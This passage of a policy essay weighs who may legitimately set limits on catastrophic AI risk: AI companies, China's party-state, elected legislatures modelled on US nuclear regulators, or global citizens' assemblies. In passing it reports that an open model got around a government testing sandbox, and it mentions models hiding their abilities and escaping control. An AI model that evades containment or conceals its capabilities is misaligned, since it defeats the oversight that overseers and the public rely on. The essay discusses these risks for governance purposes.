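A national mandate also does not cover everyone at risk. People all over the world run Chinese open models, and in August 2026 one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox, which is meant to restrict what a model can reach. A farmer in Kenya has no more say over rules made in Beijing than over those made by companies in San Francisco. China's president, Xi Jinping, partly concedes this by calling for a global framework based on consensus.

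### Binding every firm

If OpenAI holds back a dangerous model, a competitor can release a similar one and take its customers. A government can impose the same limit on both companies, so that neither loses business by being careful. China has done this in other fields. In 2021 it limited children to three hours of online gaming in an ordinary week, and the rule applied to every game company. *State, Society, and Market*, by the legal and political scholars Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, uses China's rules against gaming addiction as a case study. It argues that China's mix of state, social and commercial pressures has achieved goals that the United States and the EU cannot currently achieve or even contemplate.

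The CAC has started writing rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These are sensible demands, and a company could not impose them on its rivals through its own framework.

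There is less evidence that the state would put safety ahead of profit. TC260 ranks innovation first, with preventing risk as the aim, but in the same sentence gives development and security equal weight. If an official had to rule on a lucrative model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, the official could cite that sentence to justify either approving or blocking the model.

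Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, defends this flexibility. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen said regulators should match the strictness of safety measures to the specific risks they find, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it does not settle when the remaining risk is too high.

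The state's power to bind every firm is also incomplete. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard issued by China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration. In an introductory note, its English translators at Georgetown University questioned how far regulators could enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wrote that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Even if the state can stop its companies from racing each other, it may still want them to outcompete the United States.

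Supporters of the party-state can point to its wider record. In its white paper on democracy, the government credits the system with ending absolute poverty and with success against Covid-19. Growth on China's scale is strong evidence of competence at development, but weaker evidence of an ability to prevent rare disasters, which depends on people being able to report bad news.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people while officials reported inflated harvests and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. In a much smaller case, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. Companies suppress warnings too. OpenAI used to tell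 departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Journalists exposed the practice in 2024, and the company dropped it within days. An engineer who notices that a model is hiding its abilities needs journalists who are free to publish the warning, wherever the model is built.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

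On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to support that control. This was in the second of his four recommendations, after openness and innovation-driven development. The speech is good evidence of what China's leaders say they want.

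Two months later TC260 put nearly the same sentence into Framework 3.0 and took up the four "questions of the times" that Xi had asked about AI. Officials can evidently turn a leader's concern into national guidance in weeks, much faster than Congress has managed. But this also shows that authority runs from the top down, since TC260 was answering questions posed by the head of the Party.

What Xi means by control is less certain. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought this speech contained Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but she found no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment the way AI safety researchers abroad do. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025)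 had judged that Beijing probably supported China's AI safety institute mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Carnegie added that motivation to address catastrophic risk might be limited in China, "as elsewhere".

Chen and Xu object that much foreign scholarship explains everything China does about AI by the Party's wish to survive. Such scholarship attributes policies that help the economy to the Party's need for growth to justify its rule, and policies that benefit ordinary people to its wish to keep them content so they don't rebel. Chen and Xu argue that social values and commercial interests also shape the rules, and they decline to say whether the Chinese model is good or bad.

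Their complaint has merit, because a theory that can explain a strict rule and a lax rule equally well gains no support from either. Motives also matter less to legitimacy than both sides may suppose. Elected politicians pass popular laws partly to keep their jobs, and the laws are no less legitimate for that. A party leader's sincere wish to prevent a pandemic would not give that leader the right to decide how much pandemic risk other people should accept.

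### Whole-process people's democracy

Chinese officials do claim that right on democratic grounds. Their term is "whole-process people's democracy", which the State Council Information Office's white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (2021) defines as a combination of electoral and consultative democracy under Communist Party leadership. It covers elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. The idea is that people should take part throughout policymaking, whereas Western voters may have little to do between elections.

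The main institution is a system of people's congresses. It works as follows:

1. Voters directly elect deputies to the congresses of townships and counties. These two levels held 94.5% of the country's 2.62 million deputies at the end of 2020.
2. Those congresses elect the deputies to the level above, and so on up to the National People's Congress, which has about 3,000 members.
3. The National People's Congress makes laws and appoints the president, the premier and other state leaders.
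4. The Party recommends candidates for these posts, and the congresses place them in office through legal procedures.

Eight other parties exist, but they accept the Communist Party's leadership and serve as its advisers. The white paper says "there are no opposition parties". It argues that a country's own people should judge its democracy by whether promises are kept after elections and whether people can take part in public affairs.

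Some of this criticism of Western practice is fair. Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, but few voters had AI in mind, and nobody asked them how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. A system that properly consulted people at each stage could well do better.

But people can judge their government only if they have some way of delivering a verdict. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) as "a system in which parties lose elections", and the Communist Party cannot lose one. In March 2023 the National People's Congress elected Xi to a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. One of the white paper's own tests is whether the exercise of power is "genuinely subject to public scrutiny and checks", which is hard to reconcile with unanimous votes for a single candidate.

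*What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) cites research by the political scientist Melanie Manion, which found that introducing village elections raised trust in the lowest level of government, but mainly where the elections gave villagers a meaningful choice.

### Political meritocracy

The Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell defends Chinese government without relying on the claim that it is a democracy. In *The China Model* (2015), he argued that large countries do best with democracy at the local level, experiments at the middle levels and political meritocracy at the top. In a political meritocracy, officials rise through examinations and decades of work in lower posts, and their superiors promote them for ability and virtue. Bell was describing an ideal that China only partly meets, and he discussed the country's corruption at length.

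Bell argued that voters often know little about policy, and that politicians who face an election every few years have reason to neglect dangers that may take decades to appear. Bell also pointed out that elections leave out people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations, whom an AI catastrophe could also harm. An official with a secure career could in principle give these people's interests more weight than an elected politician would.

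Chinese officials' incentive to limit AI depends on what gets them promoted. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to rise when their economies grew faster. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no evidence that growth helped members of the Party's Central Committee advance, although factional ties did. Neither result is reassuring about AI safety. If growth earns promotion, an official who blocks a profitable model immediately hurts their own prospects, while one who allows a 1-in-1,000 risk will almost certainly have moved on before anything happens. If promotion depends on connections instead, officials are not being selected for merit.

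The American political scientist Robert Dahl raised an objection to rule by experts that would apply even if the party-state did select the wisest officials. He wrote *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) at a time when a few specialists made decisions that could have killed millions. He argued that these decisions were moral as well as technical, and that experts had no special knowledge of how much risk a society should run or what it should give up to avoid it.

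In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund granted that some people might know better than others how a society should act, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, authority over others needs a justification that reasonable people subject to it could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the wise are. His question applies to OpenAI's safety staff as much as to TC260. Bell himself treated legitimacy as one of the main problems for political meritocracy and suggested that a referendum, which the Party has not held, might let Chinese people endorse the system.

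### Popular trust and hidden dissent

Defenders can cite surveys in place of a referendum. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm that polls 28 countries each year, found that 86% of its respondents in China trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. Academic surveys have produced similar results. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents reported "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government.

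These figures concern sociological legitimacy, people's belief in a government's right to rule, and even on that subject they support the party-state's case less than they appear to. If trust conferred the right to set limits on AI, Alibaba would have about as good a claim as the CAC, because 83% of Edelman's respondents in China trusted business, almost as many as trusted government, and 90% of those asked trusted global companies headquartered in China.

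Edelman also left some questions about government out of its Chinese questionnaire, including whether government serves everyone's interests fairly. It says it omits politically sensitive questions in some countries so that neither it nor its respondents break local laws. People who know that a question is too sensitive to ask may reasonably be careful when answering a related one. The economist Yasheng Huang, whom Truex quotes, compares asking Chinese people to rate their leaders to giving them a "single-choice exam".

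Researchers have tried to get around this problem with list experiments, which let people reveal an opinion without stating it. In one version, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a list of four items: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. They say how many they trust, but not which ones. The second group does the same with "the central government" added to the list.

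Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, both groups should trust the same number of the original four items on average. Suppose the first group's average answer is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.87. The difference of 0.77 comes from the extra item, so about 77% of people trust the central government. An answer of "three" doesn't reveal whether a particular respondent trusts it, but an answer of "five" would. The list includes drug users to make it unlikely that anyone will trust all five items.

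In *Support for government in China*, the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel compares five studies that used this method. The table gives their estimates and the gap between each estimate and the answers people gave when asked directly.

| Year published | What the experiment measured | Estimate from the list | Drop from direct questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Trust in the national government | 88% | 4 points |
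| 2018 | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| 2019 | Confidence in the national government | 66% | 25 points |
| 2022 | Trust in the central government | 77% | 14 points |
| 2022 | Trust in local government | 67% | 5 points |
| 2024 | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | 25–30 points |

The smallest drop for the national government came from in-person interviews, where respondents may have felt less anonymous and some people count the items on their fingers. The other studies recruited people online, and online samples in China tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Truex concludes that support for the Party is broad but almost certainly inflated in surveys, and that no one has yet combined a good national sample with a valid method for sensitive questions. He has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

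Fear seems to explain much of the gap. In the 2024 study's online surveys, only 8% of people who would not protest against the government said they feared the consequences when asked directly, but the list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting. Deference may matter too, since people who care most about making a good impression exaggerated their trust in the central government the most.

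The lists also pointed to a possible disagreement between the National People's Congress and the public. In March 2018 the Congress voted by 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. In an online survey over the next three months, about 60% of people who took a side said they supported the change. The list experiment estimated support at about 37%, with a margin of error wide enough to include a majority.

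Even sincere trust may depend on what people have been allowed to read. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because most students did not seek out sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read it, many kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially.

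On balance, the evidence suggests that most Chinese people trust their central government, though by a much smaller majority than direct surveys imply. That counts in the party-state's favour, and is more than most AI companies could show. Surveys on AI itself also support the party-state's case. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Four in five expected AI to do more good than harm, and about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. But students at the country's two leading universities are hardly typical, and their support for regulation does not show how strict they think it should be.

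### Refusing the risk

Good results and high public trust support the party-state's claim to be a competent judge of AI risk, but they don't give the people who bear that risk any way to refuse it. Similarly, a patient who trusts her surgeon completely will give the surgeon's advice more weight, but she can still refuse an operation, and the hospital needs her consent even if the surgeon has never lost a patient.

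No government can let each citizen refuse pandemic risk separately, since a limit on that risk protects either everyone or no one. Someone who loses a democratic vote on AI also has to live with the risks it permits, but she can say publicly that the limit allows too much risk, join others who agree and try to replace the legislators who set it. A Californian who thought SB 53 too weak could campaign against the governor who had vetoed a stricter bill.

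The woman in Chengdu has fewer options. She may be able to comment on a draft standard, and an official may agree with her. If the official disagrees, she has no opposition party to vote for, and she would risk prison by organising one.

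## The case that only publicly authorised bodies may set the limits

The public has not authorised any AI company to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and the Chinese Communist Party has never won that authority in an election it could have lost. Some critics conclude that neither may decide. In their view, engineers at a company or a ministry can advise, but the final say belongs to a body the public has empowered.

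These critics disagree about which publicly authorised body should set the limits. Most favour elected legislatures, working through regulators they create by statute. Others, such as the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, would ask ordinary people chosen by lot to set them.

### Risk limits in other industries

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, he compared independent monitoring of his company to bank supervision. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank regulators are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but added that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market flotation. Tom Wheeler, who once chaired the Federal Communications Commission,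 the American telecoms regulator, also stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest.

A conflict of interest is a reason to take a decision away from companies, but it doesn't show who should have it instead. Other dangerous industries offer a guide. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in all four. Some limits are numerical and others are not:

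| Industry and country | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation |
| Nuclear power, France | Nuclear safety authority | The same, less than once in 100,000 years |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Mainly a duty to reduce risk until further cuts would cost far too much for the safety they bring |
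| Airliners, United States | Federal Aviation Administration | A catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours at most |
| Food, United States | Food and Drug Administration | Maximum daily intakes for particular chemicals |
| Medicines, United States | Food and Drug Administration | No single number, but benefits must outweigh risks |

When a public body sets the safety limit, a company has to prove that its product is safe enough, and its competitors in the same country face the same requirements. Aircraft makers know more about their aircraft than any regulator does, but they don't choose how often an airliner may crash. So the fact that a developer knows more about its models is a weak reason to let it choose the limit.

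Regulators can still rely too much on that knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then investigated and tightened the law. Legislators often wait for such a disaster before acting, which is dangerous when a single accident could kill 100,000 people. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976.

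### The US nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to answer much the same question that AI now raises. Congress created it in 1974 to take over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting nuclear power. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set out to say how safe a reactor needed to be:

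1. In 1981 it held workshops on possible goals.
2. In 1982 it published a draft and invited public comment.
3. In 1983 it revised the draft and began a two-year trial.
4. In 1986 it adopted a final policy, to which two commissioners attached separate views.

The policy says that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. To make this measurable, the NRC decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. An average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the limit works out as follows:

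0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

The NRC set a similar 0.1% goal for deaths from cancer. The commissioners could not derive 0.1% from physics, and they could have defended 1% or 0.01%. But they proposed the figure in public, explained it and answered to a Congress that could change the law. Courts could also overrule the NRC, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck down one of its rules on upgrades to existing plants because the rule let the agency consider cost when deciding what protection the law required.

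The nuclear figure does not transfer easily to AI, because the NRC wrote its goal for people who live near a plant, and a model's potential victims may live anywhere. Suppose again that an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths, this time somewhere in the United States. Spread over 340 million people, the risk adds about 3 in 10 million to the average American's yearly risk of death, which would meet the NRC's goal.

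A limit on how often disasters happen leads to a different result. Behrens and Özcan report that the NRC also wants the chance of a large radioactive release to stay below 1 in a million per reactor each year. The US has roughly 95 reactors, so their combined limit is a little under 1 in 10,000 each year. The AI system's risk would be more than ten times that, and a large release would probably kill far fewer than 100,000 people. A regulator that borrowed from nuclear power would therefore have to choose which measure to apply, and that choice would determine whether the model was acceptable.

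Americans have also disagreed about whether an agency should make such choices at all. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a federal limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the agency had not first shown a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1-in-1,000 risk of death significant, but not a risk of one in a billion. Justice William Rehnquist went further and argued that Congress itself had to decide how to weigh lives against costs. On his view, even a well-run AI agency would lack authority to set a risk tolerance unless Congress gave it clear guidance. California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk tolerance, so it meets neither standard.

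### Chauncey Starr and the role of technologists

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found quantitative risk analysis. In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them. He later recommended that nuclear power never expose anyone to more than the ordinary risks of life, about a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, and that designers aim for about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.

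Starr also observed that societies count harm in different ways. The same number of days is lost when one person is disabled for a year as when 365 people are disabled for one day. Someone concerned with individuals will think the first case worse, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. Starr thought autocratic governments and military organisations gave too much weight to the welfare of the regime as a whole, while democracies considered both the whole and the individual. In an autocracy, he wrote, officials could treat the social cost of an accident as proportional to the expected harm, which made the decision "rather automatic".

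According to Khlaaf and West, Starr believed that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators then decide whether to accept it, taking public attitudes into account. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of exceeding that role. They argue that talk of an arms race with China has helped developers replace established standards with looser ones, and that companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering but removed much of their meaning.

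Starr's career supports the distinction between advising and deciding. He worked in the nuclear industry and recommended specific numbers, but he had no power to impose them. But Khlaaf and West's history makes American democracy look a little better than it was. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years without telling the public what chance of an accident it considered acceptable. Khlaaf and West also write that technologists are "exclusively" seeking to set the thresholds, though Microsoft proposed a licensing regulator in 2023 and Anthropic now wants a public agency that could block its models.

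They dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, which many AI researchers would dispute, but their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on that judgement. If the risk is greater than they think, the public has an even stronger claim to set the limit.

### What American polls show

American opinion seems to favour public control. The 86% support that Austin cites for independent safety standards, even if they slow development, comes from a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which that support crossed party lines. The 57% for immediate federal regulation comes from a *Wall Street Journal* poll, in which 63% also favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In an earlier Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

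Sampling error cannot explain majorities this large, since even in a random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 86% would have a margin of error of about two points. The wording of the questions is a bigger concern. "Independent safety standards" could mean rules set by a federal agency or by a private auditor, so the 86% includes people who want quite different bodies in charge. The question about a pause covered both AI models and data centres, so someone who only wanted to stop a noisy data centre near their home might well have said yes.

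Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals. They are even less useful for choosing between a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People who had never thought about catastrophic AI risk might give similarly unhelpful answers about its probability.

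The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want rules and will accept some delay to get them. Finding out how much risk they would accept would require giving them the risk estimates, explaining the benefits they might lose and letting them think about it. Legislators are supposed to weigh the risks and benefits on voters' behalf, and citizens' assemblies are meant to let ordinary people do it themselves.

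### People outside the electorate

Even an ideal Congress would represent only Americans, about 4% of the world's population. China has about 17%, so nearly four in five people live in neither country. Philosophers have proposed two main principles for determining who should have a say in a decision.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first need to know who may vote. The principle offers a way to choose the voters without an earlier vote. But who is affected depends on which option wins, which may depend on who votes. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible option might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote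 on nearly everything. If that proved impractical, he thought countries should at least accept limits on what they may do to outsiders, or compensate them.

Robert Nozick had already argued that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. He is right, but a rejected suitor had no right to the marriage, whereas the farmer in Kenya does have a right not to be killed. A narrower principle, covering only decisions that put people's lives or other basic rights at risk, avoids Nozick's objection and still includes the farmer.

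The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting rules. It matches how democracies normally work, since Californians vote on California's laws and Kenyans do not. It also keeps each vote meaningful, because nobody shares every decision with eight billion others. Goodin later argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that this principle also includes more people than its supporters expect, because states often claim authority over people abroad. American export controls on AI chips, for example, bind many foreign companies.

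For catastrophic risk, though, the all-subjected principle leaves out most of the potential victims. The Kenyan farmer doesn't have to obey SB 53 or the CAC's measures, and only OpenAI's own staff have to follow its safety framework. Taken strictly, the principle would let a company expose the whole world to a pandemic without consulting any outsiders, as long as its rules bound only its employees. The narrower all-affected principle fits this case better.

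People can have a say in a decision without having a vote on it. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify the affected countries and let their public comment, but the home country still decides. China has not joined the convention and the United States never ratified it, but a similar treaty on AI could let foreigners object to a proposed limit before it took effect.

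Governments have made little progress on anything stronger. At Seoul, countries promised to define shared thresholds and intended to have them ready for the next summit, in France (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That summit, in February 2025, produced none. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

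### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore hopes to include the rest of the world sooner through sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) sets out an early version of the idea. Everyone in a population should have a roughly equal chance of selection. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, assemblies usually have 40 to 800 members, who often spend 40 hours or more discussing an issue with one another, experts and interested groups. Because there are so few members, organisers can pay them properly for their time.

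Taiwan used this method in 2024 to deal with scam advertisements that featured deepfakes of celebrities. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and thousands of people volunteered. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, a site about Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that a lottery chose 447 of them to match the country's demographics. They met in 44 virtual rooms, and 85% of them agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. The legislature then passed a law with support from several parties. Tang says that participants had to convince the others in their group before an idea could advance.

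The Taiwanese example is encouraging, although the account of it comes from the people who ran it. Only a few per cent of those who received the message volunteered. A lottery among the volunteers can correct for age or region, but not for an unusual interest in politics. A limit on catastrophic risk would also divide people more than scam advertisements, which are familiar to everyone and which almost nobody defends.

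In September 2026 Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a global assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 1 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other side slows down, a rival should slow down when:

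3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3

Each side therefore needs enough confidence in the other, but neither needs a world government to compel it. Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness everyone finds credible. AI companies' evaluators could check a laboratory's work, but only against the company's own thresholds, which would do little to reassure a rival government. An independent assembly could help provide that reassurance.

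The argument depends on the payoffs. If Washington or Beijing values winning the race alone more than a shared slowdown, it will prefer to race even when the other side slows down, and no witness can change that. Landemore and Tang are right that a race need not have these payoffs, but officials who talk of winning at all costs may believe it does.

A month earlier Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a broader plan to write a global constitution for AI. It would say what people want the technology to do and what it should never do. The plan has three stages:

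1. AI systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible, and a concluding global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier texts.

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that final assembly, partly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started. She acknowledges that, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court could enforce its decisions against governments. Governments that ignored them would still damage their reputations, and might lose access to joint research or supplies of chips. But the countries best able to withhold chips or research include those the assembly would most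 need to restrain.

If the 1,000 seats in such an assembly followed population, Americans would have about 42, Chinese citizens about 172 and Kenyans about seven. The farmer's chance of selection would be about 1 in 8 million, the same as an American billionaire's. A large assembly would also be likely to include unusual views. A view that 1% of people hold would be missing from more than a third of random groups of 100, but from only about one in 23,000 random groups of 1,000.

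There are precedents for citizens' assemblies that cross borders. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* counts ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 members in all. Including China would be harder, because the party-state would have to allow random selection, and the Chinese members might be no more candid than the survey respondents who hid their opinions of the central government.

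National citizens' assemblies have had mixed results even in democracies. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the constitution to allow abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Six years later, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording. France's citizens' convention on climate produced 149 proposals. The government weakened or dropped many of them, and the convention's members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The assemblies' recommendations gained legal force only when voters or legislators adopted them.

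Critics also worry about what happens after an assembly disbands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics than to temporary groups of citizens. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that an orderly search for consensus can conceal disagreement and exclude people. They want the public to be able to challenge decisions later, which requires the means to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. Voters who are unhappy with an assembly's decisions also cannot remove its members once it has dissolved, as they could remove a legislator.

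Another difficulty is that the assembly might not choose caution. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety would not come up as a concern in most countries. People without reliable electricity may care more about cheap medical advice than about a small chance of disaster. Supporters of strict limits who want the world to decide have to accept that the assembly may reject those limits.

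### Competence and speed

Most people cannot assess whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but they could leave that estimate to experts and decide only whether to accept the risk. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) makes a similar division. It argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to investigating a technical incident, which requires specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information.

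Expert disagreement makes this harder. If one group puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, members have to decide whom to believe as well as how much risk to accept. Legislators and company executives face the same problem. A public body could at least say openly how it would treat the uncertainty. For instance, it might require developers to meet the limit even on the more pessimistic estimate.

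Speed is a more serious problem for both kinds of public body. The NRC took about seven years to adopt its goals, while OpenAI began rewriting its framework after sixteen months. Legislators can shorten the process. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, much as health officials set safety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Kornbluh also suggests that Congress write default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, as it once did for hazardous waste.

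An assembly could also decide in advance which emergency measures officials may take, so that they can act quickly within those bounds when a model escapes. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* even counts slowness as an advantage, since deliberation may delay development just enough to take safety into account, but this works only if developers wait for the assembly's decision.

### Elected governments that favour acceleration

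The Trump administration has an electoral mandate and wants faster development. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official as saying, "We need to win this SI [super intelligence] race absolutely." People who think elected governments have the right to set the limit must accept that a government may choose a high one.

That is a real drawback of democracy, but the administration has not set a limit in the way this view requires. Congress has not voted on how much catastrophic risk to accept, and Trump has relied on threats and a voluntary accord. If Congress held public hearings and then passed a law accepting a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, that decision would have a far better claim to authority than any company's framework, at least over Americans. Opponents could campaign to repeal the law, though people abroad would still have grounds to object.

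A separate agency gives less protection from such a government than it once did. Kornbluh reports that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Trump had already removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, a month after ordering the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Kornbluh would therefore put specific duties into the statute, give the agency its own source of money and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. The federal government's AI testing centre also has little money, about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

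### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich supports democratic government but opposes most calls for more public participation in AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argued that these calls rest on a weak foundation, because using AI does not generally need the kind of democratic justification that a state's power over its citizens does. He also argued that broad participation is redundant where legislatures and agencies already govern AI, and that it makes unjust demands on people's time. In his view, it might also create moral problems when the public overlooks something important, and it would be a poor remedy for the injustices that concern its supporters.

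Himmelreich's first point is persuasive for most decisions about AI, such as how politely a chatbot should answer. But exposing people to a risk of death without their consent is at least as serious as many uses of states' legal power, such as collecting a parking fine. Catastrophic risk therefore needs the kind of justification that he thinks most AI does not.

The charge of redundancy is weaker now because no legislature or agency in the United States has set a maximum level of catastrophic AI risk, and no global body could. His concern about time is fair, but it applies more to mass consultations than to small, paid assemblies. The public may well overlook the interests of future generations, but a chief executive under pressure to launch a product may overlook them too.

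Himmelreich proposes making the agencies and executives that already make decisions more democratic. The NRC set its safety goals in roughly this way, with a public draft, a written explanation and courts that could intervene. Anyone who thought 0.1% too high could send the commission a comment, including a Canadian living across the river from an American reactor, but only Americans could also write to a senator who represented them.

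## Public consultation by AI companies

An AI company could copy much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure without waiting for a law. It could publish a draft limit on catastrophic risk, invite comments from anyone and explain which ones it accepted. Several companies have asked the public for advice, sometimes on a large scale, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave. Their safety frameworks contain very little about consulting the public.

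### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

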